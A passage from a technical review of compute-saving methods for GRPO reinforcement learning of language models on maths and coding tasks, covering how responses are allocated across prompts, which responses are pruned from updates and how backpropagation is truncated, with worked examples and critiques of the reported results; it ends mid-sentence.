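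Liu and colleagues changed the batch size and learning rate along with the group size. With groups of 512, each step used 128 prompts instead of 512, so the number of responses per step was eight times as large, and they raised the learning rate by a factor of 2.8 to match. Without a run that used the same batch size but smaller groups, such as 16 responses to each of 4,096 prompts, we can't tell how much of the gain came from larger groups and how much from larger batches. They also tested only two group sizes.

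The paper's theoretical explanation is less convincing than its experiment. It covers a single training step in the simplified model described earlier, where each possible answer has its own logit. The total probability of correct answers changes by the sum of three terms. Two of them, from raising sampled correct answers and lowering sampled incorrect ones, are never negative. The third comes from unsampled answers. If the sampled rewards are positive on balance, the step lowers the logits of these answers, including the correct ones. This term shrinks as the group grows, because fewer answers go unsampled.

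The theorem leaves out the group mean, although the training recipe subtracts it. With the mean subtracted, the logits of unsampled answers don't change, as in the analysis by Yu and colleagues, so a small step can't reduce the total probability of correct answers, whatever the group size. One correct answer can still lose probability to another. This happened with small groups in a simulation by Liu and colleagues, but not with very large ones. The higher share of mixed groups and the larger batch seem more plausible explanations for the real training run.

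### Why the experiments disagree

Studies disagree about group size mostly because they differ in the total number of responses per batch. Small groups worked well when extra prompts kept the batch the same size, and poorly when the batch shrank with the group.

Prompt difficulty probably explains some of the rest. The untrained Qwen models in Wu and colleagues' experiments solved 32% and 47% of the MATH test problems, so many of their training prompts would have given mixed pairs. The distilled model started at 65% and lost the most from small groups. The model in BroRL had already trained for 3,000 steps, and 59% of its prompts produced no contrast in 16 attempts.

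These experiments offer little support for a third possibility, that small groups preserve average accuracy (pass@1) but reduce the range of problems the model can solve at least once in $k$ attempts (pass@k). Wu and colleagues measured an average pass@32 of 57.7% with groups of two and 57.8% with groups of 16, a smaller gap than for average accuracy. The distilled model's pass@32 on AIME 2025 fell from 56.4% to 46.8%, but that drop amounts to about three of the competition's 30 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH gained almost five points on the same test. In the sweep by Zhang and colleagues, groups of two kept 71% of the improvement in pass@8, about the same as for average accuracy.

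### Replacing or predicting zero-signal groups

DAPO keeps the group size fixed but replaces zero-signal groups with groups from new prompts. If a fraction $m$ of groups is mixed, meaning they contain both correct and incorrect responses, the software has to generate $1/m$ groups on average for each one it uses. In the BroRL baseline, where 41% of groups are mixed, that is 2.4 groups. With groups of two, at most half are mixed on average, so the software has to generate at least two for each one it uses. The overhead grows as the model learns to solve its training prompts.

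Dropping zero-signal groups saves time even if they aren't replaced. Zhang and colleagues ran DAPO with the same generation compute as GRPO, and each step took 26.1 minutes instead of 34.3. Accuracy was practically the same (34.1% and 34.0%).

GRESO uses each prompt's past rewards to predict whether its next group will have zero signal, and if so, skips the prompt before generating any responses. It keeps updating these predictions, so a skipped prompt can return. The prediction takes almost no compute. Gholipour and colleagues list the reported results as generation 2.4 times as fast, up to 3.35 times fewer responses, and almost unchanged accuracy (61.5 and 61.3).

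The weakness is that GRESO has no history during the first pass over the data. Jiang and colleagues found that the first pass over MATH could account for around 80% of the final improvement in models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They also compared GRESO with GRPO and with their own method, VIGOR, on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | GRESO, same number of responses | GRESO, about twice as many | VIGOR |
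|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.5 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.6 | 36.7 | 37.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 49.0 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 42.9 | 41.8 | 43.1 | 43.4 |

With the same number of responses, GRESO did worse than GRPO on three of the four models. It did better than GRPO with the same number of updates, but needed about twice as many responses to make them. GRESO may therefore be a more efficient form of DAPO without being more efficient than GRPO.

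### Dividing 32 responses among four prompts

Other methods change the group sizes. Suppose a batch has four prompts with success rates of 0.02, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.98, and a budget of 32 responses. An even split gives each prompt eight. The prompts at 0.02 and 0.98 then each have only a 15% chance of a mixed group, while the prompt at 0.5 is almost certain to have one.

VIP aims for the least noisy gradient. It estimates each prompt's success rate with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here predicts the rate for one prompt from results on prompts with similar text. It then solves an optimisation problem for the group sizes that minimise the variance of the policy gradient. In a simplified version, prompt $j$ contributes noise in proportion to $p_j(1-p_j)/G_j$. For a fixed total, the sum is smallest when

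$$G_j \propto \sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$$

For the four prompts, this gives groups of about 4, 11, 13 and 4.

A different aim is to make as many groups as possible mixed. If the software can look at each reward before deciding what to generate next, it can stop once a group has one correct and one incorrect response. This takes an average of

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - 1$$

responses, or 3 at a success rate of 0.5, 5.25 at 0.2, and 50 at 0.02 or 0.98. The two middle prompts use about eight responses between them, which leaves about 12 for each of the others.

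| Success rate | Even split | Chance of mixed group | Least noise | Chance of mixed group | Stop once mixed (average) | Chance of mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 | 15% | 4 | 8% | 12 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 83% | 11 | 91% | 5 | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 99% | 13 | nearly 100% | 3 | nearly 100% |
| 0.98 | 8 | 15% | 4 | 8% | 12 | 21% |
| **Expected mixed groups** | | **2.1** | | **2.1** | | **2.4** |

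The least-noise allocation reduces the noise by 22% but slightly lowers the expected number of mixed groups, from 2.12 to 2.07. Stopping early raises that number but leaves the middle prompts with only three and five responses, which makes their contrasts noisier. No division of 32 responses gives the extreme prompts a good chance of a mixed group, since each needs 50 responses on average to produce one.

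VIP also depends on knowing the success rates. Jiang and colleagues point out that predicting these rates from text lets VIP adjust group sizes from the start of training, but that noisy predictions can make the allocation unstable.

### Allocating in rounds

VIGOR measures reward variance during generation instead of predicting it. Every prompt in the batch gets 2 responses. The half with the highest reward variance get 4 more, the highest-variance half of those get 8 more, and the highest-variance half of those get another 16. Half of the prompts end with 2 responses, a quarter with 6, an eighth with 14 and an eighth with 30, for an average of 8.

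Two responses give only a crude estimate of a prompt's reward variance. Their rewards either match, giving zero variance, or differ, giving the maximum, and they match half of the time even when the prompt's success rate is 0.5. The method still worked better than choosing prompts by difficulty or at random. Qwen2.5-3B needed 2.3 times as many responses to reach its target accuracy under GRPO as it did with this method. On programming problems, GRPO used 1.49 times as many responses to bring Qwen3-8B to the same score. Averaged over three seeds, the model finished at 45.7% with this method and 44.0% with GRPO.

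The final gains in mathematics, between 0.5 and 1.3 points over GRPO, are less certain because Jiang and colleagues sampled only one answer per problem and reported each method's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks. Generating in four rounds could add waiting time, but in their measurements generation and checking took about as long as in GRPO.

### Extra attempts for unsolved prompts

Zhang and colleagues' method, AERO, has a budget of 16 responses per prompt but starts with eight. If all eight are wrong, it generates two more at a time until one is correct or the shared budget runs out. This reduced the share of prompts with no correct response from 33.6% to 26.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 24.4% to 17.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

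When a group's responses remain all correct or all wrong, AERO replaces their mean reward with an estimate that is never 0 or 1. With $c$ correct responses out of $n$, the estimate is $(c+1)/(n+2)$. For eight wrong responses, the estimate is 0.1, so each response gets a small negative advantage instead of zero. In a separate test, adding this estimate to GRPO raised average accuracy from 31.8% to 32.2%.

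Total compute per step fell by about half, and steps ran 1.8 times as fast for the smaller model and twice as fast for the larger one. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 34.5% for the smaller model and from 46.9% to 48.0% for the larger one, and only the second increase came close to statistical significance. On programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 23.8% to 26.4%.

This saving came entirely from the update phase, because AERO trains on an average of only 4.6 responses per prompt. Generation took exactly as much compute as in GRPO, so little of the saving comes from better allocation. The main ablations remove the steps that discard responses, so they don't show how much the extra attempts contributed to accuracy.

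### Planning one response at a time

The newest of these methods decides after every single response which prompt should get the next one. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, treat the choice as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions with uncertain outcomes. For each prompt $j$, let $\alpha_j$ be one plus the number of correct responses so far, and $\beta_j$ one plus the number of incorrect ones. The estimated success rate is

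$$\hat p_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_j + \beta_j}$$

which starts at 0.5. The value of a situation is the value expected after the best next choice:

$$V(\alpha,\beta) = \max_j\big[\hat p_j V(\alpha + e_j, \beta) + (1-\hat p_j)V(\alpha, \beta + e_j)\big]$$

Here $e_j$ adds one to the count for prompt $j$. The calculation works backwards from the end of the budget, where the value is the quantity the designer wants to maximise. In the main experiments this is the lowest reward variance of any prompt in the batch, so the rule tries to give every prompt responses with different rewards.

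The software computes the best choices once, before training, and stores them in a table. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues trained on batches of four prompts, with 16 responses to allocate on each of two GPUs. The table for this setup needs about 735,000 entries. A table for eight prompts and 64 responses would need about 27 quadrillion, so the exact method is practical only for very small batches.

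The experiments covered four models on up to four datasets each, with an average of eight responses per prompt. Adding the method to GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO improved accuracy in all 42 comparisons. The average gain over plain GRPO was 4.2 points. The gain on MATH ranged from 1.2 to 6.0 points, and gains tended to be larger on datasets with a wider spread of difficulty.

These gains are larger than those from other allocation methods, perhaps because one more mixed group makes a large difference in a batch of four prompts. The choice of objective seems to matter less than one might expect. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues tried six, some favouring unsolved prompts and others prompts of medium difficulty, and all six beat plain GRPO on average, by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The team chose its main objective by test scores, which probably overstates that objective's gain a little.

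The results compare methods at equal numbers of responses, not equal time. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues say the method adds no optimisation overhead during training, which is true of the table lookup itself. But each choice depends on the previous reward, so following the rule exactly means finishing and scoring one response before starting the next, which loses the batching that makes GPU generation efficient. VIGOR's four-round rule is cruder but keeps most of that efficiency.

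### The hardest prompts

Favouring prompts with high reward variance leaves fewer responses for prompts that the model rarely solves, from which it may have the most left to learn. In the worked example, the least-noise allocation halves the number of responses to the prompt with a success rate of 0.02. Gholipour and colleagues describe the general problem. If a rule keeps prompts with a probability proportional to $w(x)$, training maximises an average reward weighted by $w(x)$ instead of the average over the original prompts. If the rule removes a prompt permanently, any later decline in the model's performance on it goes undetected during training.

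Most of the methods avoid removing prompts permanently. GRESO keeps revising its predictions, VIP reduces a prompt's share without dropping it, and VIGOR assesses each prompt afresh whenever it comes up. Jiang and colleagues add that VIGOR shifts to harder prompts automatically, because the variance of easier ones falls as the model masters them. They found that the average difficulty of the MATH problems receiving responses rose during training. They also generated eight extra responses to prompts that VIGOR had left with a small budget, and only 7.9% of those prompts were in the high-variance range.

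That figure shows that VIGOR seldom skips prompts of medium difficulty. It doesn't settle the objection, because the model would usually fail all eight extra attempts at a prompt with a success rate of 0.02, and the prompt would then count as correctly skipped.

A better defence is that hard prompts need many more responses to produce a mixed group. At a success rate of 0.02, a mixed group takes an average of 50 responses, and the same 50 would produce about 17 mixed groups at a success rate of 0.5. If training on those easier prompts raises the hard prompt's success rate to 0.1, a mixed group then takes only about 10 responses. This works only if what the model learns carries over to the hard prompt. Extra responses don't always help either, since the unlearnable MATH prompts described earlier barely improved even with groups of 64.

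The six objectives offer a rough test of the opposite policy. One counts the prompts with at least one correct response, so it directs responses to unsolved prompts. It averaged 60.3% across the models and datasets. The lowest-variance objective, which often gave its extra responses to prompts that the model already solved every time, averaged 61.6%. Both did better than plain GRPO, at 57.4%. But these scores are averages over whole test sets and could hide a decline on the hardest problems.

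## Which responses can be left out of the update?

For small models on mathematics problems, training on one correct and one incorrect response per group has given about the same accuracy as training on all 16. The choice of pair seems to matter little unless correct responses are systematically shorter or longer than incorrect ones. The software still generates and scores the full group, so only the update takes less compute.

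### Choosing by reward

Lin and colleagues designed CPPO (completion pruning policy optimisation) to keep the responses with the largest absolute advantages and discard the rest before the update phase begins. A response's contribution to the gradient is the product of its importance ratio, its advantage and its score gradient. CPPO ranks responses by advantage alone because the advantage is available as soon as the checker has scored the group, while computing the other two requires running the response through the model.

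In a group of eight responses, two of them correct, the correct ones have advantages of +1.73 and the incorrect ones −0.58. If CPPO keeps two responses, it keeps both correct ones and no incorrect ones. If six of the eight were correct, it would keep only the two incorrect ones. With binary rewards, the rarer class always has the larger absolute advantages, so CPPO keeps every response in that class before any from the other.

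The rewards in the CPPO experiments had more levels, with one point for the required format and up to two for the answer. For one GSM8K question, a response with the right format and answer had an advantage of +2.01, and one with both wrong had −1.26. A wrong answer in the right format had +0.04, and a right answer in the wrong format had +0.69. CPPO mostly discards the half-right responses in this case, which Lin and colleagues consider misleading. Once a model has learned the format, though, only the answer varies and the rewards are nearly binary again.

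They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and a 7-billion-parameter one on MATH, both with groups of 16:

| Responses kept | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (GRPO) | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| 8 | 77.7% | 75.2% |
| 4 | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 80.4% | 75.2% |
| 1 | 78.2% | 72.8% |

Zhao and colleagues later trained the same model on GSM8K, again keeping two of 16 responses, with three runs of each method. CPPO scored 76.9% and GRPO 76.6%, a gain of 0.3 points compared with more than three previously.

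CPPO's ranking of responses may contribute little to its accuracy. When Lin and colleagues discarded half of each group at random, GSM8K accuracy was 77.0%, almost the same as with the full group. Discarding the half with the smallest absolute advantages gave 77.7%, a difference of about nine of the 1,319 test problems. Accuracy was clearly worse, at 74.2%, only when they discarded the half with the largest advantages.

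PODS (policy optimisation with down-sampling), from Xu and colleagues, keeps the subset of responses whose rewards have the greatest variance. In their example, four responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the best two to keep are those with 0.2 and 0.8. They also prove that when PODS keeps $m$ of $n$ responses, the subset with the greatest variance always consists of the responses with the $k$ highest and $m-k$ lowest rewards, for some $k$.

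The proof is a swapping argument. Suppose a subset includes a response with a below-average reward but leaves out one with an even lower reward. Swapping the two moves a reward further from the mean, which can't reduce the variance. The same holds above the mean, so repeated swaps lead to a subset made up of the two ends of the list. This gives a fast procedure:

1. Sort the responses by reward, and compute running totals of the rewards and of their squares.
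2. For each $k$ from 0 to $m$, use the running totals to calculate the variance of the $k$ highest and $m-k$ lowest rewards.
3. Keep the subset with the greatest variance.

Sorting is the slowest part and takes $O(n \log n)$ operations. To choose 16 responses from 64, the software checks 17 subsets instead of about 490 trillion.

With binary rewards, PODS keeps equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses where it can. From the group of eight, it would keep one correct and one incorrect response. It then recomputes the advantages from these two responses alone, which gives +1 and −1, as it would for any such pair.

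Xu and colleagues justify the rule by the strong contrast it preserves, but the rule also limits noise. By the earlier formula, an even split between successes and failures minimises the variance of the contrast for a given number of responses. In the group of eight, keeping both successes and two failures halves the work and raises the variance by half, while keeping one success and one failure triples the variance relative to the full group.

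PODS had higher test accuracy than GRPO after the same training time in all six set-ups tested, which covered mathematics and chemistry with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, with 16 of 64 responses kept, the maximum-variance rule did better than choosing responses at random, with evenly spaced rewards or with the highest rewards. On average, random choice gives the same update as ordinary GRPO with 16 responses, so it serves as a control for the effect of generating extra responses.

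Generating eight responses and training on two is very different from generating only two, because a group of eight is more likely to contain both correct and incorrect responses (90% against 38% at a success rate of 0.25). Much of the benefit of the discarded responses may come from making it more likely that there is a correct and an incorrect response to compare.

*Learning More with Less* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3S, a method that selects responses to maximise the variance of their advantages instead of their rewards. Within a single group, D3S selects the same responses as PODS because an advantage is a shifted and rescaled reward. The results differ when D3S selects across groups, since lopsided groups contain the largest advantages. Xu and colleagues warn that selecting across prompts can over-sample a few prompts of extreme difficulty.

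The theoretical support for D3S is a proof that the upper bound on the gradient's norm increases with advantage variance, but a larger gradient isn't necessarily more accurate. D3S prunes heavily at the start of training and less later, to avoid overfitting to responses with large advantages. It also selects tokens within the responses it keeps.

### Advantages that no longer sum to zero

Zhao and colleagues based BPPO on their gradient-similarity measurements. It keeps the shortest correct response and the shortest incorrect one. Unlike PODS, it uses advantages calculated from the full group. In the example, the two kept responses have advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, which sum to +1.15.

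Write $s_+$ and $s_-$ for the score gradients of single correct and incorrect responses, and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ for the class averages, with any division by length folded in. The four methods then turn the same group into different updates:

| Method | Responses kept | Sum of advantages | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | all eight | 0 | $0.43(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$ |
| CPPO | both correct | +3.46 | $1.73\,\bar s_+$ |
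| PODS | one of each | 0 | $0.5(s_+ - s_-)$ |
| BPPO | shortest of each | +1.15 | $0.87s_+ - 0.29s_-$ |

BPPO's update splits into a contrast and an average:

$$0.87s_+ - 0.29s_- = 0.58(s_+ - s_-) + 0.58 \cdot \frac{s_+ + s_-}{2}$$

The average contains whatever the two responses have in common. This shared part cancels in GRPO and PODS, but here it has as much weight as the contrast. CPPO's update subtracts nothing, so it reinforces everything the two correct responses share.

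Xu and colleagues found that recomputing the advantages after selecting responses gave better accuracy on GSM8K than keeping the advantages computed from the full group. They suspect this is because the recomputed advantages sum to zero.

Much stronger evidence comes from Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GRPODropout*. Their method removes correct responses that the model was already likely to write. It aims to stop training from shrinking the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses. For each response, they estimate the effect of the update on entropy as

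$$h_i = \frac{A_i}{G}(z_i - \bar z), \qquad z_i = -\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $z_i$ is the response's surprisal, which is low for high-probability responses, and $\bar z$ is the group's average. In practice, the method divides $z_i$ by the response's length. Reinforcing a high-probability correct response makes $h_i$ negative, and so does suppressing a low-probability incorrect one. The method removes the responses with the most negative $h_i$ until the total is no longer negative. It then puts back any incorrect ones, because a further calculation suggests that they reduce entropy less than high-probability correct responses do.

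Suppose the two correct responses in the example have per-token surprisals of 0.20 and 0.36, and the six incorrect ones each have 0.32. The group's total is negative, and removing the correct response at 0.20 makes it positive. The remaining advantages, one of +1.73 and six of −0.58, sum to −1.73, so GRPODropout subtracts their mean, weighted by the responses' probabilities. This changes them to +1.99 and −0.32.

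Without that last step, training collapsed. Average accuracy over ten benchmarks was 28.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 16.0% for a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 54.1% and 63.0% under plain GRPO. The larger model solved only 0.4% of GSM8K problems. With the step, the two models reached 55.0% and 65.9%. Using a plain mean instead worked equally well for the larger model but lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.8 points.

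CPPO and BPPO also leave advantages that don't sum to zero, yet neither collapsed, probably because the sign of the sum varies between prompts. The sum is positive on prompts that the model mostly fails and negative on prompts that it mostly solves, so the errors partly offset each other across a batch. GRPODropout removes only correct responses, so without recentring the sum is always negative, and each update lowers the probability of whatever the model tends to write.

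### Does selection bias the gradient?

With binary rewards, a rule that looks only at rewards can't change the direction of a prompt's average update. Let $p$ be the model's success rate on the prompt. It is the total probability of all correct responses, so its gradient is $p$ times their average score gradient. The same argument works for the incorrect responses, whose total probability is $1-p$, and the two averages are

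$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{\nabla p}{p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[s \mid \text{incorrect}] = -\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}$$

Making correct responses more likely pushes the model in the same average direction as making incorrect ones less likely, because both average updates lie along $\nabla p$, where $p$ is the probability of a correct response. Doing only one of them therefore keeps that direction. This assumes one update per batch and no division by response length. A single update can still point elsewhere, because the gradient component that responses share averages to zero over many responses but not over two.

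Selection does change how much weight each prompt gets. The figures below give the average size of the update relative to full GRPO, for a success rate equal to the share of correct responses:

| Correct responses out of eight | CPPO, keeping two | PODS, keeping two | Random pair, full-group advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The figures are the same for groups with six and seven correct responses. The factors differ between prompts, so a change in the learning rate can't absorb them. All three rules give relatively more weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, and PODS does so least.

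Selecting responses by anything besides the reward can also change the direction of the update. The shortest correct response isn't a random draw from the correct ones, so its average score gradient is no longer $\nabla p/p$. The same is true of the responses left after GRPODropout removes likely ones.

### Random pruning with a correction

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*, remove the bias altogether. Their method, DPPO (dynamic pruning policy optimisation), keeps every response whose absolute advantage is above the group's average. It drops each of the others with a fixed probability $r$ and gives the survivors more weight to compensate. If $P_i$ is the probability of dropping response $i$, the update is

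$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\ \text{kept}} \frac{A_i s_i}{1-P_i}$$

A response appears in this sum with probability $1-P_i$, which cancels the denominator, so $\hat g$ averages to the full GRPO gradient. This is called Horvitz–Thompson weighting. DPPO treats prompts in the same way. Before generation, it may skip prompts from the half that had the smallest average absolute advantage when the model last answered them, and it gives more weight to the prompts it keeps from that half. The derivation leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

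In the group of eight, the average absolute advantage is 0.87, so both correct responses stay in the update. With $r = 0.5$, three of the six failures also stay on average, each with double weight.

An unbiased update can still be very noisy. With $r = 0.9$, the highest rate that Zhu and colleagues tested, all the failures are dropped in 53% of updates. The update then reinforces the two correct responses, and no negative advantages offset the part of the gradient they share. When exactly one failure remains, it gets a weight of ten and the weighted advantages sum to −2.3. Their sum is zero on average, but almost never in a single step.

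For a given number of retained responses, the noise is smallest when each response's chance of being kept is proportional to the norm of its signed update. The absolute advantage is a rough proxy for that norm. On this basis, a correct response in the example should be three times as likely to be kept as an incorrect one, but DPPO at $r = 0.9$ makes it ten times as likely.

The experiments used groups of five responses. With $r = 0.9$ for both prompts and responses, accuracy on MATH rose from 77.0% to 80.2% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 77.4% to 79.1% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Pruning only responses, with $r = 0.5$, gave 80.0% and 78.6% respectively. On GSM8K, all the differences were below one percentage point.

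There is no obvious reason why an unbiased but noisier version of the same gradient should beat the original, so something other than the correction must explain the gains on MATH. The noise might help, or the runs might differ by chance. The headline gain of 3.4 points over six benchmarks is also doubtful. About two-thirds of it comes from two years of the AIME competition, with 30 problems each. For all four methods, the reported AIME scores are identical for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests an error in the results. Without AIME, the gains over GRPO are 1.7 and 1.4 points.

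CPPO scored about two points below GRPO on the remaining four benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to bias, but it could also be because CPPO doesn't cancel the part of the gradient that responses share. Their comparison doesn't separate the two causes because it has no run that recentres CPPO's advantages.

### Length as a hidden reward

Zhao and colleagues tested which two responses to keep. Pairs with one correct and one incorrect response gave higher accuracy than two correct or two incorrect ones, on both GSM8K and MATH. They then compared five ways of choosing a mixed pair from a group of 16, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K:

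| Correct response | Incorrect response | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | random | 76.83% | 248 |
| shortest | shortest | 76.62% | 159 |
| longest | longest | 75.51% | 297 |
| longest | shortest | 74.45% | 493 |
| shortest | longest | 39.83% | 117 |

The random pair did as well as the shortest pair, so choosing short responses does not improve accuracy, but it shortens the model's output by about a third.

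In the last row, the response that the update reinforces is nearly always shorter than the one it suppresses, so the model can satisfy the training signal by writing less, whether or not the answer is right. The selection rule has the same effect as a large penalty on long responses, even though the reward does not include length. The reverse pairing rewards long responses, and it doubled the output length while lowering accuracy by only about two points.

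It is more likely that differences in length obscured the differences between right and wrong reasoning than that the output was simply too short to contain the solution. In another run, BPPO's responses averaged 126 tokens, only nine more, and it still scored 76.1%, although that run also restricted updates to the start of each response.

Pairing the shortest correct response with the shortest incorrect one mostly cancels the effect on length, because the update penalises short wrong answers as well as rewarding short right ones. But if 12 of 16 responses are correct and both classes have the same spread of lengths, the shortest correct response falls on average at the 8th percentile of length and the shortest incorrect one at the 20th. On prompts that the model usually solves, the correct response in the pair therefore tends to be shorter. This may explain why output became so much shorter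 without any explicit length penalty.

The size of the hidden reward can be worked out for the correct side. If a fraction $u$ of the correct responses to a prompt are shorter than a given one, choosing the shortest of $k$ multiplies that response's average weight by

$$k(1-u)^{k-1}$$

For $k = 2$, the weight falls steadily from 2 for the shortest responses to 0 for the longest. For $k = 12$, it is close to 12 for the shortest responses and 0.006 for a response of median length. Correct solutions of ordinary length then have almost no influence on the update, and this effect grows with group size.

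With groups of 32, training on only the shortest pair of responses gave 74.4% accuracy on GSM8K, against 77.0% for GRPO. This version packed pairs from many prompts into each batch, so it made far fewer updates. When Zhao and colleagues matched GRPO's number of updates, accuracy with the shortest pair was 77.9%, so the lower score probably came from making fewer updates, not from choosing short responses.

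### Rare solutions and the range of answers

Pruning might discard the one correct response that uses an unusual method, and so narrow the range of solutions the model can produce. When a group has a single success, CPPO, PODS and BPPO all keep it. GRPODropout can drop a lone success if the model was likely to generate it. The remaining failures then all have the same advantage, so recentring sets their advantages to zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

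The risk is greater when there are several correct responses. Suppose one of four correct responses uses an unusual method. If the software keeps one of the four at random, it discards the unusual one three times out of four. When it keeps the unusual one, that response gets the combined weight of the correct responses instead of a quarter of it, so its average influence is unchanged and only the noise increases. Random choice therefore doesn't systematically narrow the range of answers, but a rule that selects responses by their content can.

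A pruning rule can also favour unusual solutions. Yang and colleagues used their measurements of token overlap to design FastRL, a pruning method that removes near-duplicates. It sorts a group's responses by advantage, goes through each set of equal advantages in turn, and drops any response whose Jaccard similarity to one already kept is above 0.2. Five near-copies of a solution then count once, whereas ordinary GRPO gives a common solution more influence because it appears more often in the group. This biases the gradient towards rarer solutions and towards penalising rarer mistakes. If pruning has removed many responses, FastRL also generates fewer in later passes over the data.

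Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on geometry problems with groups of eight, and averaged accuracy over four other benchmarks:

| Responses kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (GRPO) | 51.3% |
| Random 75% | 51.8% |
| Random 50% | 51.6% |
| Random 25% | 50.1% |
| One per advantage value | 52.1% |
| FastRL | 52.6% |

Randomly dropping half the responses again did no harm. Keeping a random quarter was worse than keeping one response for each distinct advantage, probably because two random responses often have the same reward and offer no contrast. Adding the overlap test improved on keeping one response per advantage by only half a point.

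The gap was wider when the model had 16 attempts at each problem (pass@16). FastRL reached 77.2%, compared with 74.1% for GRPO. With a second training set, FastRL reached 75.2% and GRPO 73.1%. CPPO stayed within half a point of GRPO on both training sets. In these tests, at least, pruning didn't reduce the range of problems the model could solve.

GRPODropout produced a larger change. Deng and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each problem from four mathematics competitions. After GRPODropout, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 75.2% of the problems at least once, compared with 63.5% after plain GRPO, and its entropy was about five times as high. On hard problems, the number of distinct wrong answers fell from 7.6 to 4.2, which suggests that the higher entropy didn't just reflect more varied mistakes. To compare the reasoning, they had another language model summarise each response and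 measured how much the summaries differed. By this measure, the effective number of different approaches to a hard problem rose from 2.4 to 2.9.

These results cover only one of the three model sizes in the study. GRPODropout raised accuracy by 2.8 points at that size and by about one point at each of the others. Clip-Cov also gets the benefit without deleting any responses. It limits the updates on certain tokens, and it reached 76.9% on the same 32-attempt test. GRPODropout keeps about seven of every eight responses, so it does little to reduce the computation needed for the update.

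It remains unclear whether BPPO narrows the range of solutions a model produces. Its rule gives the most reason for concern because it ignores a longer correct solution whenever a shorter one exists. Zhao and colleagues tested accuracy with a single answer per problem, built from the model's most likely token at each step, which can't reveal a narrower range. Choosing a mixed pair at random would avoid the concern without lowering accuracy on GSM8K, but would give up most of the reduction in length.

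## Can backpropagation stop partway through a response?

Backpropagating through about half of each response can give nearly the same accuracy as using all of it. This has worked when the software cuts each response at a random point and reweights the tokens it keeps, and when it cuts every response at the same token position. In one experiment, cutting each response at half its own length lowered accuracy on MATH by more than 13 percentage points. These cuts speed up only the update phase, because the model must still finish each response before the checker can score it.

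### Why a prefix saves more than scattered tokens

In a causal transformer, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions, so nothing the model computes for token 501 affects the loss on the first 500 tokens. If an update uses only the loss on those 500 tokens, the software can delete the rest of the response before the forward pass and avoid computing or storing intermediate values for the deleted tokens.

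Leaving out scattered tokens saves far less. If the update skips token 500 but includes token 1,000, the forward pass still has to process token 500, because token 1,000 attends to its keys and values in every layer. The backward pass has to process it too, because gradients from token 1,000 flow back through those keys and values. The main saving is not computing the logits for token 500's own prediction.

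Masking a random half of the tokens did not shorten the update phase in Sang and colleagues' timings for Qwen3-8B. It took 312 seconds per step, the same as with every token, although they describe scattered masking as saving backward computation. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, also measured no time saving when DAPO updated only the tokens where the model was least certain (3.25 seconds, against 3.23 for ordinary DAPO).

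Masking may still help learning. In *Token-Efficient RL for LLM Reasoning*, Lee and Tong (2025) trained LoRA adapters on word problems and multi-digit multiplication, using only some tokens to compute the gradient. Their methods clearly improved on the untrained model, while GRPO on full responses barely did.

### Random cuts with a correction

The method from Sang and colleagues, NAT ("not all tokens are needed"), applies to tokens the Horvitz–Thompson weighting that DPPO applies to responses. For a response of $T$ tokens, let $\ell_t$ be token $t$'s term in the GRPO objective and $q_t$ the probability that the update includes it. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the update does include it and 0 otherwise. NAT replaces the average of the terms with

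$$\hat\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{m_t}{q_t}\,\ell_t$$

Since $m_t$ averages $q_t$ over random masks,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\ell] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbb{E}[m_t]}{q_t}\,\ell_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t$$

The same holds for the gradient, because the weights don't depend on the model's parameters. The only requirement is that every $q_t$ is above zero. A fixed cut at the halfway point sets $q_t$ to zero for all later tokens, and weighting can't correct for tokens that the update never includes.

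*Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (2017) used a similar correction for recurrent networks. It stopped the backward pass at random points and scaled up the gradients that were not cut off, which reduced memory use but added noise.

To save forward computation as well, NAT can keep a random prefix. It draws one cut-off for each response, uniformly between a minimum $C$ and the full length $T$, and keeps everything up to that point. The inclusion probabilities are then

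$$q_t = \begin{cases} 1, & t \le C \\[4pt] \dfrac{T-t+1}{T-C+1}, & t > C \end{cases}$$

For a 1,000-token response with a minimum of 100 tokens, they fall as follows:

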